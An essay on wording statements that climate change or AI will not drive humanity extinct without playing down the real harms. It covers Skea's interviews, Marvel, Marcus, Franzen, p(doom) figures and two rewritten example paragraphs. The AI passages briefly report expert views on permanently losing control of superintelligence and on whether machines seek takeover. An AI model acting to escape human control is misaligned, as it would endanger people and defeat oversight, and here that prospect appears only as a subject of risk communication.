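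The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a London group that expects emissions-cutting policies to fail, welcomed the interviews in a statement that Heins reposted. The statement quoted Skea's sentence about the world not ending but left out the next one. DW reported that Skea called it "not helpful" to imply that 1.5 °C is an existential threat, but the foundation reported that he called it "wrong and misleading for climate activists" to do so. The foundation's director suggested that Skea had accepted that the 1.5 °C goal was no longer politically viable, though days earlier Skea had said that governments could still keep it alive. A week later, *IPCC chairman rebukes exaggerated climate alarm* (2023) repeated the foundation's account in the trade publication Sustainability Matters.

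Skea also upset people who wanted faster action. Common Dreams' *Shock and Despair Are Logical Reactions to the Climate Emergency* acknowledged that he had warned of a more dangerous world and may have meant to reassure, but said "it did not land that way". It accused him of sending the message that drastic action was unnecessary, and disputed his claim about paralysis by quoting a study in which repeated threatening headlines made people feel they could do more. Skea's claim was too strong, since frightening messages about health don't usually backfire.

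In August, Skea gave a fuller account to the Spectator, a British magazine. Lazarus (2023), in *Keep calm and carry on having kids*, quotes him saying that 1.5 °C is "not an abrupt threshold" and that risks increase gradually with warming. He said that from around 2050 rising seas would make some places uninhabitable, and "they will disappear". The headline came from another part of the interview, in which Skea said it was sad that people might decide against having children because of the climate. A reader who saw only the headline would have missed what he said about the places some people stood to lose.

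### Putting the harm before the limit

Skea told Der Spiegel that "the world won't end", then warned of "a more dangerous world" in a separate sentence. The "however" in the second sentence emphasises the warning, but anyone quoting him could leave that sentence out, as the foundation did. The warning was also vague. It didn't say who would be in danger or from what, so it was less vivid than the reassurance.

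Stating the harm and its victims first helps keep audiences from thinking the speaker has nothing serious to report. The headline of Osaka and Yoder's Grist article did this by calling climate change a catastrophe before asking whether it was an "existential threat", so someone who reads only the headline still learns that scientists expect a catastrophe. In the passage UCLA reprinted in *Daniel Swain in Grist*, Swain says he doesn't think climate change is an existential threat "to humanity or 'life on Earth'".

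This order is weak because the reassurance comes last, where it gets the most emphasis. Gates mentioned serious consequences before denying "humanity's demise", and the denial still made the headlines. A speaker can avoid this by mentioning extinction first, in a subordinate clause. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* introduces its argument with "whether or not it will bring about our extinction", followed by the catastrophic harms that AI might cause. The sentence ends on the harm, but a frightened reader won't learn from it how likely extinction is.

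"Although warming will not wipe out humanity, it will make whole islands uninhabitable" gives both facts and ends on the harm. It works best after a sentence about the islands, so that the passage also begins with them. A hostile editor could still cut the sentence in half, but the cut would be more visible. This advice follows from how "but" and "although" work in ordinary language. Only an experiment could show whether readers who see this order expect more deaths or act differently.

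### Every fraction of a degree

Another technique is to say that every increment of warming matters. Skea used it before he became chair, in the UN interview *Jim Skea*, subtitled "Every fraction of a degree of warming matters". Hayhoe said that suffering increases with each tenth of a degree. In Wettengel's (2023) *Limiting global temperature rise to 1.5°C “politically no longer manageable”*, the climate scientist Oliver Geden said that every tenth of a degree would still matter after the world passed 1.5 °C.

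This wording guards against the mistake of thinking either that everything is lost once warming passes 1.5 °C or that anything short of extinction is tolerable. If harm rises with each fraction of a degree, cutting emissions is worthwhile at any temperature.

However, this wording can make climate change sound smoother than it is. Mann told Gizmodo that the West Antarctic ice sheet or a major system of ocean currents might collapse at some level of warming, and that nobody knows precisely which. Such a collapse would cause a jump in harm. Skea's wording can still be right, because he said that the *risks* rise gradually. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse at some unknown point between 1.5 °C and 3.5 °C, with every point equally likely. That range contains twenty tenths of a degree, so each further tenth adds five percentage points to the chance of causing a collapse, even if the collapse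 itself is sudden.

A tenth of a degree also sounds trivial to anyone who thinks of the weather outside. A speaker can add a consequence that scientists have estimated, such as how many more people would be exposed to dangerous heat. This technique doesn't work as well for AI, which has no agreed measure like temperature. The argument for the wording is sensible, but Skea, Hayhoe and Geden relied on climate science when they used it, not on research into how audiences respond.

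### Saying how likely and how bad

In September 2026, estimates that AI researchers had long discussed among themselves reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several estimates from prominent people in the field.

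| Speaker | Outcome | Probability | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Over 10% | Next decade |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 10–20% | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given |

These figures are easy to confuse because people in the field call them all "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. A listener could conclude that Amodei is more worried about extinction than Hubinger is, although Amodei's figure covers a wider range of outcomes.

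Giving the probability and the severity separately guards against this and lets a speaker call extinction improbable without calling it unimportant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, came close to separating the two. He wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better safety methods, and that "most people could die" if this happens. He makes the condition and the possible severity clear, but doesn't say how probable the deaths are.

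The technique is demanding for listeners. According to Axios, people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Even when Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately, people rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of present ones, though the experiment didn't test whether explaining the difference helps.

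### "A small chance" instead of "unlikely"

Mann told Gizmodo that extinction seemed "very unlikely" in all but the most severe scenarios. He could have said there was "a small chance" of extinction in the less severe scenarios. Both phrases fit the same estimate, but in experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, "unlikely" directed attention to reasons an event would not happen. "A small chance" keeps attention on the danger, so listeners are less likely to conclude that no precautions are needed.

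People take both phrases to mean much larger probabilities than the ones discussed here. Readers in the first of those experiments put "a small probability" at 15% on average. If the chance that climate change will cause extinction is one in 10,000, as 80,000 Hours guesses, that average is 1,500 times too high. They put "unlikely" slightly higher, at 19%. A speaker should therefore give the number as well, for example "a small chance, perhaps one in 10,000". The experiments support the choice of words, but they didn't cover extinction and showed no clear effect on readers' own concern.

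### Existential for whom?

Kennedy Mbeva, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Gizmodo that climate change could count as an existential threat to small island states because their territory might disappear. He added that some Pacific islands were already discussing migration to countries such as Australia. Naming the island states helps keep listeners from assuming that if humanity survives climate change, every country will too. It also lets the speaker explain that climate change can be existential for some countries without being existential for humanity.

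But naming distant victims can make everyone else feel safe. Swain told the Covering Climate Now panel that he read Gates's memo in New York at the same time that several people in the city drowned in a downpour. He complained that Gates had dismissed the idea that New York has problems with climate change. A speaker addressing New Yorkers could mention both the islands and flooded basements.

Some indirect evidence supports including the audience's own region. In the experiment by Cutler and colleagues, a message about recent disasters near the reader increased effort for a climate charity. The message didn't use the word "existential" or contrast one place with the survival of humanity, so the result supports talking about local harm more than this particular phrasing.

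### "Failed to go extinct"

The climate scientist Kate Marvel argues that avoiding extinction is too low a standard. In her Scientific American essay *We're Not Literally Doomed, but...*, she calls climate change "overwhelmingly horrific" and lists economic damage, desperate refugees and the loss of things people love. She says only near the end that she doesn't think it will make humans extinct, and then writes that we can aim for something "a little bit better than 'not doomed'".

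Hausfather paraphrased this remark when he discussed Gates's memo with the panel. He pointed out that poverty, hunger and war don't cause extinction either, but are still huge problems that need addressing. Marvel compares the demand for an apocalypse to superhero films, whose makers seem to think audiences won't care about anything less than total destruction.

She accepts that humanity will survive, but not that survival alone makes the situation acceptable. Her remark is a good answer to someone who says "at least we won't die out". It is less useful to a government deciding how to divide money between dangers, because the difference between extinction and a recoverable disaster may matter a great deal to that decision. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may also feel that the joke avoids the question.

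Jokes are also easy to quote out of context. In the same essay, Marvel writes "we are doomed", then explains in the next sentence that everyone eventually dies. A hostile editor could present that line as a scientist predicting the end of humanity. Her remark is memorable, which is probably why Hausfather repeated it, but its popularity with other climate scientists doesn't show that it persuades people who disagree with them.

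### Gary Marcus on AI

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has for years expected serious harm from AI without expecting extinction. In Taipei Times (2023) he said he wasn't that concerned about extinction "at least for now", but worried about systems that people can't control well, whose risks were "maybe not literally existential". After Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus replied on his blog with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He limits the title's denial to the years before 2030, and he says in the subtitle that AI is already causing harm and that there are "many real risks".

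Marcus thinks the power AI companies have gathered is itself highly dangerous, and writes that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove to be among the worst things humanity has ever done. Less than a month later, he appeared in a much more alarming headline, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). The article reports his warning that AI will cause deaths and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. The two headlines are consistent, though they sound opposed, because AI can kill many people without killing everyone.

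His title states its scope precisely, with "all humans" and a date. The less careful subtitle dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which is likely to put off readers who have those fears and might have learned from his reasons.

It also helps to say which part of the danger one is denying. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of three factors: the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut off electricity for weeks in a region of 50 million people, and that 1% of them would die if it did. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 50 million × 0.01, or 50,000.

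Marcus questions both the hazard and humanity's vulnerability. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over the world or will be soon, and he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. The computer scientist Cal Newport concentrates on the hazard. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Rapid progress in AI, such as the past year's leaps in autonomy and hacking ability that Axios describes, weakens Newport's argument much more than Marcus's doubts about vulnerability. A listener who knows only that both men reject predictions of extinction can't tell that they expect different amounts of harm or what evidence should change their minds.

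### Disclaimers that come too late or too often

The headline of *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) also includes the words "you shouldn't be either". In the article, Franzen, a technology journalist, says he is much more worried about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill" one another, and that he sees great value in political efforts to make AI safe. Readers who see only the headline get his reassurance without learning what he fears.

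A disclaimer after a headline like this can fail even with people who read it, because they have already guessed which side the writer is on and may take the disclaimer as a formality. Common Dreams noticed Skea's warning and still thought his message was that all would probably be well. The headline is also about how to feel, while the disclaimer gives facts, and readers need a strong reason to start worrying again after reading that they shouldn't. "The people to fear are the ones using AI" would have put Franzen's actual worry in the headline. Writers often don't choose their own headlines, but they can put the harm in the first sentence, where an editor looking for a headline can find it.

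Adding more disclaimers may not help either. Before giving his reasons, Franzen explains that agreeing with Donald Trump on this question doesn't mean agreeing with him in general. After a short summary of his argument, he includes a section of "disclaimers, disclosures, and qualifications" about his career, his father's engineering work and the model rockets they built together. These details may make him seem more honest or likeable, but readers have to get through them to reach the full argument.

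Repeating a disclaimer can also raise the suspicion it is meant to prevent, because listeners wonder why the speaker needs to keep saying that she isn't minimising the disaster. They want to know about the disaster, but an assurance like "I take this extremely seriously" is about the speaker and is hard to check. They learn more about the danger from "Rising seas will make some islands uninhabitable", which is about as short. One such fact should do more to prevent suspicion than several assurances, though this, too, is a judgment about how people listen, not an experimental result.

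### Two paragraphs rewritten

Here is an invented paragraph that uses facts from Skea's Spectator interview:

> Climate change is not an existential threat. Humanity will survive 1.5 °C of warming, and in the IPCC's scenarios the average person will be five times as well off in 2100 as today. But rising seas will make some small islands and coastal places uninhabitable from around 2050, and the risks increase as the planet warms.

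The same facts can support a very different impression:

> From around 2050, rising seas will make some small islands and coastal places uninhabitable. For the people who live there, climate change threatens everything they have built. Every fraction of a degree raises the risks for them and for everyone else, so every fraction we prevent helps. Humanity will survive 1.5 °C of warming, and in the IPCC's scenarios the average person will be five times as well off in 2100 as today, but whole islands can disappear even as that average rises.

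The rewrite starts with the islands, which followed "yes" in the original and so read as a concession to an opponent. Readers learn who is in danger in the second sentence. Replacing "as the planet warms" with "every fraction of a degree" gives them a reason to act at any temperature. The rewrite drops "not an existential threat", because the phrase is false for some islands, but keeps the narrower claim about humanity and 1.5 °C. It also keeps the good news about incomes, since leaving that out would mislead in the other direction, with an explanation of why an average doesn't cancel the loss. The original's last sentence is cut because it only repeated the first.

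The second invented paragraph is about AI:

> AI is very unlikely to kill us all. There is no scientific way to work out the odds, so there is no reason to listen to the researchers who say 10%. People may use AI to make biological weapons or knock out power supplies, and some people will probably die, but that is people misusing a tool, not the apocalypse.

A fairer version might read:

> People may use AI to make biological weapons or knock out power supplies, and some people will probably die. There is also a small chance that AI will kill everyone. I would put it far below the 10% that some researchers give, but there is no scientific way to work out the odds, so my estimate could be wrong, as could theirs.

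The rewrite puts the probable deaths first instead of mentioning them as an aside. It replaces "very unlikely" with "a small chance", and "far below 10%" keeps readers from taking the phrase to mean 15%. The biggest change concerns uncertainty. The original dismissed other people's estimates for lacking a scientific method but treated its own as safe, even though it had the same problem. The rewrite also drops the distinction between a misused tool and the apocalypse, because that distinction doesn't make the deaths less serious, though it may matter for deciding how to prevent them.

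Both rewrites could still fail. Neither fits into ten seconds on television, where a speaker would do better to state the main harm and leave extinction for a follow-up question.

### When to leave it out

These techniques are for speakers who need to mention extinction. If nobody in the audience expects it, denying it corrects nothing and makes listeners wonder whom the speaker is arguing with. Common Dreams made this complaint about Skea, saying that people already know the world won't end at 1.5 °C. That is probably true of many of its readers, but Skea was speaking to the general public, and it is less true of the young people in Hickman's survey, more than half of whom agreed that humanity is doomed.

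AI audiences may now be more likely to need an answer. Franzen cites a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, with about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The firm works with Democrats, and a technology think tank has criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions. People can expect a threat to humanity's survival without expecting humanity to die out, so the share who expect extinction is presumably smaller. Even so, a speaker who discusses AI with the public can reasonably expect some listeners to fear extinction.

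A city engineer explaining flood defences to residents has no reason to volunteer that climate change won't end humanity. The residents want to know which streets will flood, how often, and what the city will do, and the statement would sound absurd or insulting. If a resident asks whether there is any point in building defences when everyone is going to die anyway, the engineer should answer him directly. MIT Climate similarly uses the question about extinction as the title of its page, so most people who read the answer have chosen to ask.
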